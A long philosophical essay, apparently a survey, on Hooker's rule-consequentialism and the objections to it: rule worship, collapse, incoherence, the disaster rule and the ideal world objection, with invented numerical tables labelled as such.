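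Most act-consequentialists would not judge a set of rules simply by how often it leads to the best act. Hooker compares a procedure that produces 990 ideal acts and 10 disasters with one that produces 1,000 acts that are each slightly worse than they could have been. The second never produces the best act, but it may do far more good. Act-consequentialists and rule-consequentialists therefore both have a reason to prefer rules that avoid rare catastrophes, even if those rules lead to many small losses.

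### Reasons to accept the theory

Hooker's main argument for rule-consequentialism is that it fits and explains people's moral convictions. He uses the method Rawls called reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they support each other. He treats some convictions, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, as more certain than any theory. Act-consequentialism conflicts with other convictions, since it permits a murder that does slightly more good than any alternative and demands that people make sacrifices until giving more would hurt them more than it helped anyone else.

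One response is to require only that results be good enough. Hooker tests this with a case adapted from Mulgan. A person can press a button that saves fifty people from terrible pain or one that saves forty-nine, and neither requires any sacrifice from her. On this view she may choose to save forty-nine. Most people think that would be wrong, and the rule about doing good for others supports this judgment, since it favours the act that helps people more.

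The argument from fit depends on estimates of each rule's effects, and nobody can check those estimates. A defender who already believes people should keep their promises is likely to estimate the effects of a promise-keeping rule generously, so the match between the code and her convictions proves very little. This problem is more serious for rules about when a person may lie or how much she must give away than for rules against murder and theft, which almost any estimate would support.

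A second argument is that the purpose of morality is to produce good consequences, so people should accept rule-consequentialism if accepting it would do more good than accepting any other theory. Hooker finds the claim that it would do more good plausible but unsettled. He also points out that readers who are not consequentialists will reject the premise about morality's purpose. A belief can also be useful but false. For example, children might behave better if they believed that Father Christmas kept a list.

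The third argument appeals to agreement. Harsanyi imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, so that each had a reason to consider everyone's welfare. Brandt imagined people who knew all the relevant facts, had ordinary selfish and unselfish concerns, and had roughly equal bargaining power. If such people would choose the code with the greatest expected value, that seems to give the code some authority. Parfit argued that contractualism, the view that morality depends on principles people could agree to or could not reasonably reject, leads to rule-consequentialism. Suikkanen (2022), in *Hooker's rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism*, also finds little deep difference between Hooker's view and Scanlon's. But the result depends on how the parties compare burdens. Scanlon will not add up the small complaints of millions of football fans to outweigh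 one electrician's agony, while a rule-consequentialist who adds up everyone's welfare can do so when choosing a code.

Ross is the strongest rival here because he accepts many of the same duties but denies that they need a deeper principle. Hooker answers that a single impartial principle that explains the duties is better than a list of them, if both fit people's convictions equally well. Ross distrusted this preference and warned against "a hastily reached simplicity". Hooker's principle may also give the wrong explanation. If a woman has promised to drive a friend to hospital, she seems to owe it to the friend to do so, and it would be strange for her to tell him that she came because a code requiring it has the greatest expected value.

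Woodard suggests that a rule-consequentialist might reply that her act matters as part of a good pattern of behaviour. Otherwise, he thinks, it is puzzling that the goodness of a rule should give her a reason to act. Driving the friend to hospital would then be her share in a practice of keeping promises. This makes more sense of the theory, but it still describes her reason in terms of the practice rather than the friend. Woodard also limits his argument to versions of the theory based on compliance, so Hooker cannot simply adopt it.

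### What accepting a rule does to attention

Philosophers mostly explain what it is to accept a code by listing motives and feelings. Brandt's list, which Paulson takes from Dale Miller, includes wanting to obey the rules for their own sake, feeling guilty about breaking them, disapproving of others who do, admiring people who keep them unusually well, and believing that these attitudes are justified. It does not include noticing anything, but a person can hardly feel guilty about breaking a promise if she has not noticed that she made one, so accepting a rule must involve some readiness to see when it applies.

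Paulson explains how people acquire this readiness. Two- and three-year-olds often repeat an adult's instructions aloud while ignoring them. At four or five, children begin to follow the instructions they give themselves. Later they give the instructions silently, and eventually they need none. When Paulson reads music, he has to remind himself which line stands for which note, whereas a good sight-reader simply sees the note. He thinks someone who has fully internalised a moral rule likewise sees a situation as calling for a particular act.

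He uses the same account to explain guilt. Suppose a charity's treasurer has partly internalised the rule against embezzlement and feels tempted by the money. The treasurer imagines a stern, indignant lecture and feels bad in advance. Once he has fully internalised the rule, taking the money no longer occurs to him.

If this is right, a rule can make people quicker to notice the things it mentions, such as a promise or a lie, but it may make them less likely to notice other things. A school secretary who has fully internalised the rule about the parents' list will see at once that the grandmother is not on it, but because she no longer has to think about the rule, she has one less occasion to look at the child. Paulson replies that children usually learn what a rule is for as well as what it says, so an adult can imagine someone criticising her for applying it where it serves no purpose.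 This is close to Herman's view of moral education and has the same weakness, since the secretary still has to suspect that something is unusual before she imagines the criticism. Paulson draws mainly on research into how children learn from instruction and how the brain stores what they learn, which is better evidence about learning than about whether well-taught adults overlook less.

Hooker's theory nevertheless gives people a moral reason to be attentive. The effects of accepting a code include what it leads people to notice, and a rule about helping others will do little good if nobody sees who needs help. A code that teaches people to look for distress may therefore have better effects than one that only lists the same duties.

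But teaching people to be attentive is also a burden. Suppose that training secretaries to look at each child would prevent 5 units of harm. If the burden were equivalent to 3 units, the ideal code would include the training, but if it were equivalent to 6, the code would leave the training out. In the second case, the secretary who runs her finger down the list and never looks up would be doing what the ideal code had taught her to do.

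## Rule worship and the rule to prevent disaster

A code that most people can learn has to be short, so it will sometimes give the wrong instruction. A rule-consequentialist who follows it anyway faces the outcome charge just as a deontologist does, and her defense is weaker in one respect. Kant thought that a lie wrongs people in general whatever its results, so his reason for telling the murderer the truth did not depend on them. Her rule against lying belongs to the ideal code only because of the good it does, but telling the murderer the truth does harm.

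### Smart's charge

Smart made this point in 1956 against what he called restricted utilitarianism, an early form of rule-consequentialism. He imagined a rule that is best kept in 99% of cases. Someone in a hurry, or with something to gain, does well to keep it every time. But suppose she has worked out the consequences, trusts her own impartiality and knows that breaking the rule this time will prevent some avoidable misery. Smart thought it monstrous to keep the rule then, and called doing so "superstitious rule-worship". He used almost the same phrase against deontologists in Smart and Williams (1973).

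Likewise, Smart's sailor would be foolish to steer by his imperfect tables if he had done the full calculation and was sure of it. Smart could not see why a rule's general usefulness should be a reason to keep it when doing so causes harm. He compared that reasoning to picking a man for the team because all his brothers had played for Australia.

Smart's own example is a promise made on a desert island. A dying man asks his companion to give his fortune to a jockey club, and the companion promises to. After his rescue, the companion realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it will not weaken anyone's trust in promises. Smart thought the companion should give the money to the hospital. He admitted that in practice he would probably keep the promise himself, and that anyone who found out would be right to condemn the man who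 broke it.

Many readers will feel that the companion owes something to his dead friend. Smart did not think such feelings settle anything. He said that ordinary moral opinion is partly superstitious and partly confused, and cited newspaper letters about capital punishment as evidence.

The charge of rule worship applies only to someone who knows that she is facing an exception. Smart would have told an agent to keep her rule if making exceptions led her into more mistakes than it prevented. But the householder who can see the pursuer's sword knows that his case is an exception, and a theory that requires him to keep the rule anyway needs a better reason than that the rule works in the other ninety-nine cases.

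### How a code might collapse

A rule-consequentialist could answer Smart by writing an exception into the rule. David Lyons argued in 1965 that anyone who takes this way out ends up as an act-consequentialist. His target was the kind of theory that judges a rule by what would happen if people complied with it. The argument goes like this:

1. Start with the rule "Do not steal", and suppose that a walker lost in a snowstorm will die unless she breaks into an empty hut and eats the food.
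2. Compare that rule with "Do not steal, except to survive a snowstorm". The two rules require the same thing everywhere else, and in the snowstorm the longer one does more good. A code that contains the longer rule is therefore better.
3. Make the same comparison for every other case in which a theft would do more good than leaving things alone, even if it would do only slightly more.
4. Once every such case has its exception, the rule forbids only the thefts that act-consequentialism forbids.

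The same goes for lying, promising and everything else. Rule-consequentialism would then require exactly the same acts as act-consequentialism, and its enormous code would serve no purpose.

Smart reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument. Stephen Toulmin, one of the philosophers he was criticising, held that when two rules conflict, people may decide the case on its merits. If "do whatever has the best results" is one of the rules, it conflicts with any other rule whenever following that other rule would not have the best results. People would then decide all such cases on their merits.

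Hooker replies that step 2 counts only the results of compliance. If the results of teaching and accepting a code count too, every added exception has drawbacks, because it makes the code harder to learn, easier to abuse and less reassuring to other people. The figures below are invented.

| Exceptions to the rule against stealing | Good done by justified thefts | Harm from self-serving thefts and lost trust | Burden of teaching | Net value |
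|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| One (to save a life) | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Five | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Twenty | 16 | 15 | 10 | −9 |

The first exception does a great deal of good with few drawbacks. The later ones cover cases in which a theft does only slightly more good than honesty, and they are much easier to abuse. So the best code here has one exception and forbids many thefts that an act-consequentialist would require.

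Woodard thinks Hooker has answered the objection decisively, and Jenkins (2014) agrees in *On Good People*. The reply does defeat Lyons's version of the argument, but it depends on human beings learning slowly, giving in to temptation and knowing this about each other. In a society of Hare's archangels, the code would grow until it matched act-consequentialism. That result is harmless, since archangels don't need rules. It matters more that nobody has measured how much trust an exception destroys. People already accept many excuses for a broken promise, such as illness or a cancelled train, and still rely on each other's promises. The ideal code could therefore be much longer than Hooker supposes without being endless.

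Woodard adds that even a code judged by the consequences of compliance may not collapse into act-consequentialism. Its rules may require the same acts as act-consequentialism in a world where everyone follows them, but can require different acts in the actual world, where many people don't.

### The charge of incoherence

To avoid collapse, a rule-consequentialist has to say that an act can be wrong even though it would do the most good. Critics including Richard Arneson, Robert Card and Edmund Wall object that this is incoherent. Rajczi's *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* takes an example from Card. The ideal code forbids judges to convict the innocent, but on some rare occasion a judge could prevent a riot by doing it. If good results are the only reason for the rule, it seems arbitrary to ignore them when judging this conviction.

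Jenkins doubts that the incoherence objection differs much from the charge of rule worship. But Smart's complaint is about a person who values a rule above the good it exists to do, whereas the incoherence objection is that the theory contradicts itself.

Hooker answers that there would be a contradiction only if rule-consequentialism or its followers had an overriding commitment to maximise the good, and he finds that neither does. The theory claims that people should choose rules by their consequences and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim implies that every act should do as much good as possible. The judge's basic motive may be to act in ways he can defend impartially. If he believes that acting on impartially justified rules is defensible, and that rule-consequentialism gives the best account of those rules, he can refuse to convict without contradicting himself.

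A football referee is in a similar position. Suppose the people who wrote the offside rule wanted to make matches more exciting. A referee who disallows a thrilling goal for offside is not confused, because his job is to apply the rule, not to maximise excitement.

Whether Hooker's answer holds up depends on how someone argues for rule-consequentialism. Some rule-consequentialists start from the premise that everything, including every act, should be judged by its results. They cannot use Hooker's answer, because on that premise the judge's refusal is already wrong. Others start from the weaker premise that morality as a whole exists to do good. Susan Wolf compares morality to an institution with its own offices, moves and penalties, and argues that someone can accept that its point is the greatest good without making that the point of her own life. Rule-consequentialists who start from this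 premise can use Hooker's answer, because the premise applies to the code and not to each act. But critics will ask why good results should matter when choosing a code but not when the judge acts.

Hooker accepts Wolf's picture of morality but thinks it needs support from its fit with people's other moral beliefs. His own argument for rule-consequentialism appeals to that fit from the start, and he admits in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that this makes the reply to the incoherence objection far more secure. But the reply is secure only for people who trust those beliefs. Dale Miller suspects that Hooker overstates how many of them would survive reflection, and Smart would have trusted very few.

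Rajczi agrees that Hooker has defeated the usual objection, but offers a version of it that Hooker's reply does not answer. Suppose the judge could do more good by convicting than by refusing. Rule-consequentialists rank codes by how much good they produce, which suggests that good results matter and more of them is better. If good results also give people moral reasons, the judge seems to have more moral reason to convict. Rule-consequentialists therefore have to explain why he has decisive moral reason to refuse.

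Rule-consequentialists could deny that the good that codes produce is the only thing of basic value, or say that the judge has moral reasons of some other kind. The most natural reason is that he could not justify the conviction to everyone it affects. This reason is good but belongs more to contractualism than to consequentialism, and Rajczi doubts that Parfit's Kantian version of rule-consequentialism is consequentialist in the traditional sense. Rajczi concludes that the incoherence objection exposes real drawbacks in rule-consequentialism without refuting it. Critics then have to compare the whole theory with its rivals, which takes much longer than finding a contradiction.

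### The rule to prevent disaster

Even a coherent theory may fail to protect the householder's friend. Rule-consequentialists answer this objection about outcomes with a special rule. Brandt, and later Hooker, argued that the ideal code would require people to prevent disasters even when this means breaking other rules. Like the first exception in the invented table, this rule belongs in the code because it does a lot of good and is easy to teach.

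An act-consequentialist thinks that a person should lie whenever lying would do even slightly more good, whereas the rule to prevent disaster applies only when far more is at stake. This difference counts against the objection, which critics sometimes raise, that the rule brings back the collapse into act-consequentialism.

| | Act-consequentialist | Someone who allows no exceptions | Rule-consequentialist |
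|---|---|---|---|
| **A small promise that it would be slightly better to break** | Break it | Keep it | Keep it |
| **A lie that would save a life** | Lie | Do not lie | Lie |
| **A surgeon who could secretly kill one patient to save five** | Kill | Do not kill | Do not kill |

Promises are the simplest case. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house should go even if a stranger would benefit slightly more from her afternoon, but she must break the promise if doing so would save a life. Hooker says that preventing long-lasting misery is also serious enough to justify breaking a promise that isn't momentous.

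Smart's desert island example falls between these two cases. If the hospital would spend the fortune on better furniture, the rule-consequentialist thinks the companion should keep his promise and give it to the jockey club. If the money would keep patients alive, the rule-consequentialist agrees with Smart that he should break the promise. The theories differ most over small gains, where Smart's charge of monstrousness is least convincing.

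Kant's case is easy for a rule-consequentialist. She can conclude that the householder must lie to the murderer without working out whether the murderer has concealed his purpose or what counts as a "declaration".

The surgeon case is harder because five deaths look like a disaster. If the disaster rule covers Thomson's version of Transplant, it requires the killing that made people doubt act-consequentialism. Rule-consequentialists reply by asking what would happen if everyone knew that the moral code let surgeons do this. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons kill 250 patients a year and save 1,250, a net gain of 1,000 lives, and that two million people a year need hospital treatment. If fear keeps one in a thousand of them at home, and they die there, the permission causes 2,000 further deaths and does more harm than good.

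This reasoning also applies to a surgeon who is certain that nobody will find out. If she killed someone, it would frighten no one, so an act-consequentialist has no objection to the killing. But a code that allowed secret killings would frighten everyone who learned it, whether or not she acted on it.

The verdict is right, but the explanation is hard to believe. If people were braver and only one in four thousand stayed at home, there would be 500 further deaths instead of 2,000, and the permission would save lives overall. The ideal code might then allow the killing, even though the patient would have exactly the same complaint. Philosophers including Arneson and Douglas Portmore have argued that rule-consequentialism makes moral rules depend on the wrong facts, and the surgeon case is a good example. A deontologist can say that the killing is wrong because of what it does to the patient.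 Hooker can reply that actual people are fearful, and that a code that made surgeons comfortable with killing would have other bad effects. This is probably true, but it still gives the patient's own claim only a small role.

### How bad is a disaster?

Saving one person justifies a lie, but saving five does not justify killing a patient, so how bad an outcome must be to count as a disaster must depend on the rule someone would have to break to prevent it. Hooker says this explicitly. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, explains why a single standard would not work. If one death never counted as a disaster, nobody would be allowed to break a promise to save a life, and if it always did, people would be allowed to cut off someone's legs to save somebody else.

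Even with a sliding standard, it is hard to say where disaster begins. Kahn (2013), in *Rule consequentialism and disasters*, imagines a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should obviously lie. The demon then reduces the number of victims one at a time until, at some point, the threat is only a near disaster. Arneson (2005), in *Sophisticated rule consequentialism*, asked why, if keeping a rule is irrational and wrong when it leads to disaster, it is not also so when it leads to a near disaster.

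Woollard points out that the rule against lying is a bad choice for this puzzle, since the torture of a single Londoner would justify the lie. The puzzle arises again if the demon instead wants John to cut off Harriet's finger.

Kahn thinks that "disaster" has a precise meaning here. Something counts as a disaster if letting everyone break the rule to prevent it would have better results than not letting them. One of these totals must be larger than the other, so every case has an answer. Woollard objects that this comparison leaves out the burden of teaching. People would struggle to learn a separate cut-off for every rule and every kind of sacrifice, and to believe in one. If cutting off the finger is right to save 40 people but wrong to save 39, the 40th victim changes whether the act is right, although the 39th did not. A code that treated pain on Tuesdays as special would be hard to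 teach for the same reason.

Some arbitrary lines are useful, such as Woollard's example of the 70 mph limit on British motorways, which helps drivers avoid danger and makes penalties fairer. She sees no similar use for a line drawn at an exact number of tortured Londoners, because few people ever face that choice. So she expects the ideal code to leave some cases unsettled, with the act neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden. In those cases blame may be out of place, but a certain kind of regret may be required. Like Hooker, she counts this vagueness in the theory's favour, since people would distrust a moral theory that drew a sharp line.

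She is persuasive about demons, but less so about ordinary lies. Millions of people are tempted to lie every day, and many of them can describe what they fear as a disaster. A minister may sincerely believe that his party's defeat would be a disaster for the country. A clear line would be more useful here, for the same reasons it is useful on a motorway. The vagueness that makes the disaster rule easy to teach also allows some of the self-serving exceptions that Hooker wanted a short code to prevent.

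Woollard also worries that her argument may be circular. Rule-consequentialists work out what is right from the ideal code, so they can't assume beforehand which distinctions are morally arbitrary. She suggests they could appeal to coherence instead, because a code that gave unexplained importance to Tuesdays would be less coherent.

The disaster rule closely resembles a sliding threshold in deontology, but the rule-consequentialist can explain why there is a line at all. Widening an exception does some good and some harm, and the line belongs roughly where widening it further would do more harm than good. This answers Arneson's question about near disasters, and it answers the complaint that thresholds are arbitrary better than Cook's average of people's judgements does. But the explanation does not give a number, and because the effects of codes are so uncertain, a rule-consequentialist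 who has to say how many lives would justify a killing will probably consult the same intuitions as Cook.

The rule-consequentialist does have an advantage in Alexander's case of the passer-by whom the police lure towards a bomb. If no exact number separates a disaster from a near disaster, one more person cannot turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one. The ideal code would also forbid people to create emergencies to get round its rules. But luring fifty people might make a difference, and she would then have to decide whether to ignore their lives because of how they came to be in danger.

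### Conflicts that are not disasters

Most conflicts between rules don't involve disasters. A woman has promised to help a colleague finish a report, and her brother, who has just separated from his wife, asks her to come over that evening. The code requires her to keep promises and to give her family some priority. Ben Eggleston argued in 2007 that Hooker's theory cannot plausibly handle such conflicts. If she settles them by asking which choice would do more good, she is deciding case by case, which is how Smart expected the theory to collapse. If she follows a fixed ranking of rules, it will sometimes give silly answers. Woodard suggests she may have to rely on her intuitions about which reason is stronger, and if so, she is doing what Ross recommended.

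The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Copp, Dale Miller and Woodard among those to consult on the other side. Copp holds that morality exists so that people can live together with as little conflict as possible, meeting their needs and cooperating on things that matter to them. An ideal code would serve this purpose at least as well as any other. This helps with rule worship, because someone who keeps a promise at a small loss is still serving the purpose of the rule, which is to let people rely on each other. It helps the woman with the report less, since her brother and her colleague are both relying on her.

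Woodard has also argued that people always have a reason to prevent harm, and that the disaster rule marks the cases in which this reason outweighs the others, rather than being a separate duty with overriding force. This makes the rule-keeper seem less like a rule worshipper. When she tells a truth that will cause minor misery, she counts the misery as a reason against telling it and judges that other reasons outweigh it. But this view also brings her even closer to Ross, and her main remaining claim against him is that she can explain why the reasons have roughly the weights they do.

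### Disasters that other people could prevent

The disaster rule raises a difficulty that thresholds for killing don't. Starvation is a disaster, and almost anyone with money to spare can save somebody from it, so an unlimited rule would require people to keep giving until they were poor themselves. Hooker therefore limits the sacrifice that the code can require over a lifetime. He admits that the limit is vague, and that at some point a person may refuse to do more.

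Robert Noggle objects to a lifetime limit on required giving with the case of Alice, who has already given as much as the limit requires when she comes across a child drowning in a shallow pond. Saving the child would only muddy her clothes, but the limit lets her walk past. Woollard discusses Peter Unger's case of a more expensive rescue. Bob, who is about to retire, has put nearly all his savings into a vintage Bugatti that he can't insure. A runaway trolley will kill a child unless he diverts it into the car. Most people think he must give up the car, but few think that everyone must give their life savings to famine relief.

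Woollard concludes that what counts as a disaster also depends on the sacrifice required and the person's relation to the victim. She thinks people have a duty to give regularly to those in need, and a separate duty to make large sacrifices when they are personally involved in a crisis. Someone is personally involved if, for example, she is close by, has met the victim or is the only person who can help. Such cases are rare, so the code can demand a lot in them without demanding too much over a lifetime. Her view gives the right verdict about Alice and probably about Bob.

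It also affects what people notice. Woollard chooses these features partly because they make a victim's need more noticeable to the person who could help. A rule built on them is easy to learn because it requires the most where people would notice the need anyway, but it does much less for victims who are out of sight.

### Who notices the disaster

The disaster rule is a good answer to the outcome charge. It doesn't prevent every loss, since the ideal code still requires people to keep some promises and tell some truths when doing so causes slightly more harm than good, and many near disasters could together do great harm. But a person who follows the rule will not tell a murderer where her friend is hiding. She also avoids most of the small, self-serving exceptions that act-consequentialists would have to resist one at a time.

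This assumes that the agent sees the disaster coming. When Hooker describes the employee whose boss asks whether he left work early, he stipulates that the employee cannot see that a lie is needed to prevent a disaster. The employee tells the truth, as he should. The same would be true if there were a disaster he had failed to notice.

For example, suppose that the hospital clerk with the waiting list sincerely accepts a rule to prevent disasters, and that the patient he removes is seriously ill. He would put her back at once if he knew, but his printout does not show her illness, so he never applies the disaster rule.

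If Paulson is right about how people internalise rules, accepting the rule to prevent disaster might make the clerk quicker to spot disasters, as accepting a rule about promises makes people quicker to spot promises. But disasters may be harder to spot, because they often happen to other people in other places, for reasons nobody has written down, whereas a person makes a promise herself, in words she can remember.

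A rule-consequentialist could add a duty to check for disasters before following a rule. But checking takes time and effort, as training the school secretaries did. The ideal code would therefore probably require it only in places where disasters are common, such as hospitals, and not in a school office.

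## When other people do not follow the rules

A rule-consequentialist chooses her code by imagining a society in which nearly everyone accepts it, but she has to follow it in a society where many people don't. This matters because the results of an act often depend on what other people are doing. Derek Parfit called this the ideal world objection and used pacifism as his example. If everyone accepted a rule against ever using violence, nobody would need violence for self-defence. But someone who follows the rule among violent people cannot use violence to protect anyone from them.

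The obvious amendment to "never use violence" is to add "unless someone else is violent first". Podgorski (2018) explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice?* why this doesn't help a theory that judges rules by what would happen if everyone followed them. If everyone followed the amended rule, nobody would be violent first, so the exception would never apply and the rule would do exactly as well as the original. The same is true whatever people are required to do once someone else is violent. By this standard, Parfit's example of a rule to be a pacifist unless someone is violent first, and then to kill as many people as possible, does just as well as the other two.

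### A ship, a fishing village and a gremlin

Hooker describes a ship from which ten people have fallen into the sea. Ten others are still on deck, and each could easily throw a lifejacket. One throws hers, then notices that the other nine are doing nothing. If everyone accepted the ideal code, one lifejacket each would save everybody, and teaching a more demanding rule would be a burden and would save no one else. So the code seems to let her stop while nine people drown.

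Suikkanen (2024), in *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, calls such situations divergence cases, because the code requires one act when another would have better results. In another of his cases, a village catches just enough fish with small traditional nets. If everyone changed to trawlers and large nets, the fish would run out, so the code forbids using them. But while the others keep their small nets, one villager could use a trawler, leave enough fish for everybody and spend the extra income on the village. Suikkanen thinks he should. This is less obvious than the lifejacket verdict, because the trawler is harmless only while the other villagers follow the code. Any of them could make the same argument, and if they all acted on it, the fish would run out.

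*Solving the ideal worlds problem* (Perl, 2021) discusses Holly Smith's example of a river, which reverses the situation. The river stays healthy if at least 90% of the factories along it send their waste elsewhere. When nearly all of them are already polluting it, an owner who sends her waste elsewhere spends money without restoring the river's health.

Suikkanen imagines a gremlin who makes people enormously happy if everyone accepts a rule requiring a jumping jack at noon. If not everyone accepts the rule and somebody does a jumping jack anyway, everybody gets a mild headache. In this case, most people do not accept the rule. Rule-consequentialism still seems to require a jumping jack at noon, even though it will only cause headaches.

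Suikkanen sympathises with critics who doubt that anyone can learn much from invented cases like the gremlins. He defends using them because they isolate one feature of a theory, as trolley cases do, and because an account of right and wrong should ideally hold in every possible world. Some ordinary cases also have the same structure. Modest gifts to charity, for example, do a great deal of good if everyone makes them but may make hardly any difference if few people do.

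### Changing the acceptance rate

Hooker's fixed rate of 90%, which he adopted partly so that the code would need rules about punishment, also answers the simplest version of the objection. If nine of the ten people on deck accepted the code and threw one lifejacket each, someone would be left to drown. The best code would therefore tell people to make up for one shirker, but it need not prepare them for the nine on the actual ship. A rule to throw a second lifejacket if necessary would be enough at 90% acceptance, but on the actual ship it would save only two people out of ten.

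The river case is harder. If 90% of owners accept a rule against polluting, and the rest are spread evenly along the world's rivers, every river is clean. Comparing codes by their results then gives no reason to include a clause about what to do when a river is already dirty, because the clause would make no difference.

Other philosophers have proposed different rates. Smith considered judging each rule at the rate that suits it best, though she did not endorse this in the end. Michael Ridge would average a rule's results over all rates, and Parfit would require the best rules to do best at every rate. The invented figures below show how much the choice matters.

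| Value of accepting the rule | 100% accept it | 90% | 50% | 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never use violence** | 100 | 40 | −50 | −60 | 7.5 |
| **Use violence only in defence** | 98 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 57 |

The defensive rule does slightly worse than pacifism at full acceptance because it is harder to teach. Hooker's fixed acceptance rate and Ridge's average across rates both favour the defensive rule. Judging each rule at its best rate favours pacifism, 100 to 98, although Smith thought universal acceptance would be so burdensome to achieve that most rules would do best at a lower rate. Parfit's test gives no answer because neither rule is best at every rate.

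Ridge's average therefore handles pacifism well, and it avoids the question of why 90% is better than 89%. But Ridge still has to explain why every rate should count, including rates that no society will ever reach.

Any acceptance rate below 100% also raises Smith's question about the remaining people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two societies in which 90% of people accept the same code. In one, the other 10% accept a very similar code, so the majority rarely has to settle conflicts or enforce anything. In the other, they accept codes that clash sharply with it. It also matters who the dissenters are. Podgorski considers a rule that the richest 10% should give half their income to charity. If the poorest 10% reject the rule, charities may still receive all the money, but if the richest 10% reject it, charities may receive none.

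The teaching version of the theory helps most with this problem, because estimating the results of teaching a code requires considering what the children who reject it would believe instead. But that generation of children is imaginary, and the woman on the ship has to decide what to do about nine actual adults.

Nine deaths are a disaster, and she can prevent them with almost no sacrifice, so Hooker can conclude from the disaster rule that she must keep throwing. The rule would not prohibit her from doing a jumping jack that gave everybody a mild headache. It also depends on her noticing the other nine, as Hooker stipulates she does. If she had thrown one lifejacket and gone below, satisfied that she had done her share, the rule would have saved nobody else. A code designed for 90% acceptance is better in this respect than one designed for 100%, because it gives people a reason to check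 whether others are doing their part.

### Podgorski's landmines

Podgorski thinks all these repairs are based on a mistake about the problem. Rule-consequentialists assumed that the societies they imagined were too good, so they imagined worse ones. He argues that the problem is judging one person's act by looking at any society that she cannot bring about, and he therefore calls his general version of the objection the distant world objection.

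Podgorski imagines "utility landmines", devices that do nothing until a particular condition holds and then produce an endless supply of either good or misery. Some are duds, which nobody can set off. He thinks any plausible moral theory will forbid a person to set off a harmful mine unless the alternative is even worse, and will require her to set off a beneficial one unless there is a comparably strong moral reason not to. He also thinks duds should make no general difference to what anyone ought to do, so someone who learned of one would be foolish to change her plans.

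Each repair fails if the mines are in the right places. If a beneficial mine would go off when 90% of people accepted the rule about jumping jacks, Hooker's method selects that rule, even if hardly anyone in the actual world accepts it. Ridge's average selects the same rule if the mine would go off at every rate above 80%, because its enormous benefits would outweigh the results at all the lower rates. Suppose there is also a harmful mine that will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while acceptance is low. The best code would still require people to do one.

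A disaster rule would normally prevent this. Podgorski blocks that solution by stipulating that the beneficial mine responds only to people who accept the jumping-jack rule without exceptions, so adding a disaster rule loses the benefit. The same approach would work against the teaching version if the mine went off whenever a society taught everyone the unconditional rule.

A rule-consequentialist who judges rules by compliance might also count the results of this woman keeping the rule here and now. Podgorski argues that this leads back to act-consequentialism, much as Lyons's argument did. An exception for exactly her circumstances would improve the results in the one comparison that includes her act and change nothing in the others, so the best rules could never require her to do less good than she could. Hooker's reply to Lyons does not help, because it relies on the burden of teaching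 exceptions, which a theory that counts only compliance ignores. If the theory leaves her act out of the comparison, it cannot take account of a mine at her feet.

The argument also threatens other theories, including Scanlon's contractualism and Kant's test of universal law (Rumbold 2024, *The ideal worlds objection*). Kant's borrower fails the test because nobody would lend to him if everyone in need made false promises. But if a device would give him the money in exactly that situation, his maxim would achieve its purpose and pass the test on Korsgaard's reading. A Kantian could reply that a maxim fails only if universal practice would necessarily defeat its purpose. Podgorski answers that very few maxims would then fail, since one can nearly always imagine a device that would make them work.

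### Counting only what happens

Perl agrees that duds should not matter, and thinks they matter to rule-consequentialists only because these theorists compare what would happen under different codes. He ranks each rule only by the actual effects of the acts it classifies as right. The rules must also be general, so nobody can write in an exception for himself.

Perl takes an example from Thomson, in which a sheriff can stop a mob from hanging five people by framing one innocent man. One undiscovered frame-up would save a net four lives without destroying public trust in the courts. Suppose, with invented figures, that sheriffs have done this ten times, and that trust in the courts has prevented 5,000 deaths in feuds. A rule permitting frame-ups then gets credit for saving 40 lives, while a rule requiring fair trials gets credit for saving 5,000, because fair trials created the trust.

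This gives sensible verdicts in most of the cases. Any headaches count against the jumping-jack rule, and happiness that never arrives doesn't count in its favor. Actual rescues count in favor of a rule requiring people to save others when they easily can, so the woman on the ship should keep throwing. In the river case, Perl thinks an owner may pollute if she reasonably believes the water will be dirty anyway. If enough others are keeping it clean, she may not pollute, even if her waste would make no difference, because nothing relevant distinguishes her from them. By the same reasoning, the fisherman should keep his small net, which seems a better verdict than Suikkanen's.

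Rumbold (2024), in *Does the Patterned View Avoid the Ideal Worlds Objection?*, replies that what other people did in the past can be just as irrelevant as what they might have done. Two contestants on a game show can win money for a life-saving charity if both press the green button. One refuses, so the charity will save some people if her partner presses red and nobody if he presses green. But every previous pair has pressed green, so the rule "press green" gets credit for all the lives they saved, and Perl's theory seems to require him to press green too.

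Perl could favour the rule "press green unless the other person won't". Rumbold then imagines that somebody later builds a mine that goes off when a person follows that rule. The harm from the mine would count against the rule today. His everyday example of affairs is more troubling. Most of the misery comes when somebody finds out, so a rule permitting affairs that stay secret would be credited with the pleasure but little of the misery. Suikkanen mentions the related problem that, in a society where nobody had ever done anything terrible, a rule permitting atrocities as well as good acts would have as good a record as one that forbade atrocities.

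Perl (2023), in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, distinguishes gremlins who never act from gremlins who do. He accepts objections based on idle gremlins, since living near one cannot by itself change a person's obligations. But he thinks objections based on active gremlins beg the question, because they assume that people can tell how morality would change if the facts changed.

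Rule-consequentialists already have reason to deny this. An economist might investigate whether societies do better if people may crush a stranger's toe without his consent to save a life. Most people have an opinion about this but could not do the research. Perl suggests that if their opinions are reliable, it is because communities have learned from long experience, as Mill thought, and nobody has experience of gremlins. This is a fair reply to the gremlin example, but it doesn't help with secret affairs, because people have plenty of experience with those.

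### Two rankings of outcomes

Suikkanen's own theory, published in *Moral Philosophy and Politics* (online in February 2024, in print in 2025), combines act- and rule-consequentialism. He chooses the code by ranking outcomes as an impartial observer would, based on well-being and perhaps other goods such as fairness. A person deciding what to do ranks outcomes by the same goods and also by the value, relative to her, of acting from a virtue. An act is right if no alternative would do better on her ranking, so the code no longer settles which acts are wrong.

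To count as a virtue, a trait must promote well-being among people who share it, which connects the virtues to the ideal code. It must also be desirable in the actual circumstances, both for the person who has it and for those around her. The table shows how the theory applies to the three cases and to Thomson's surgeon, with value measured in lives where possible.

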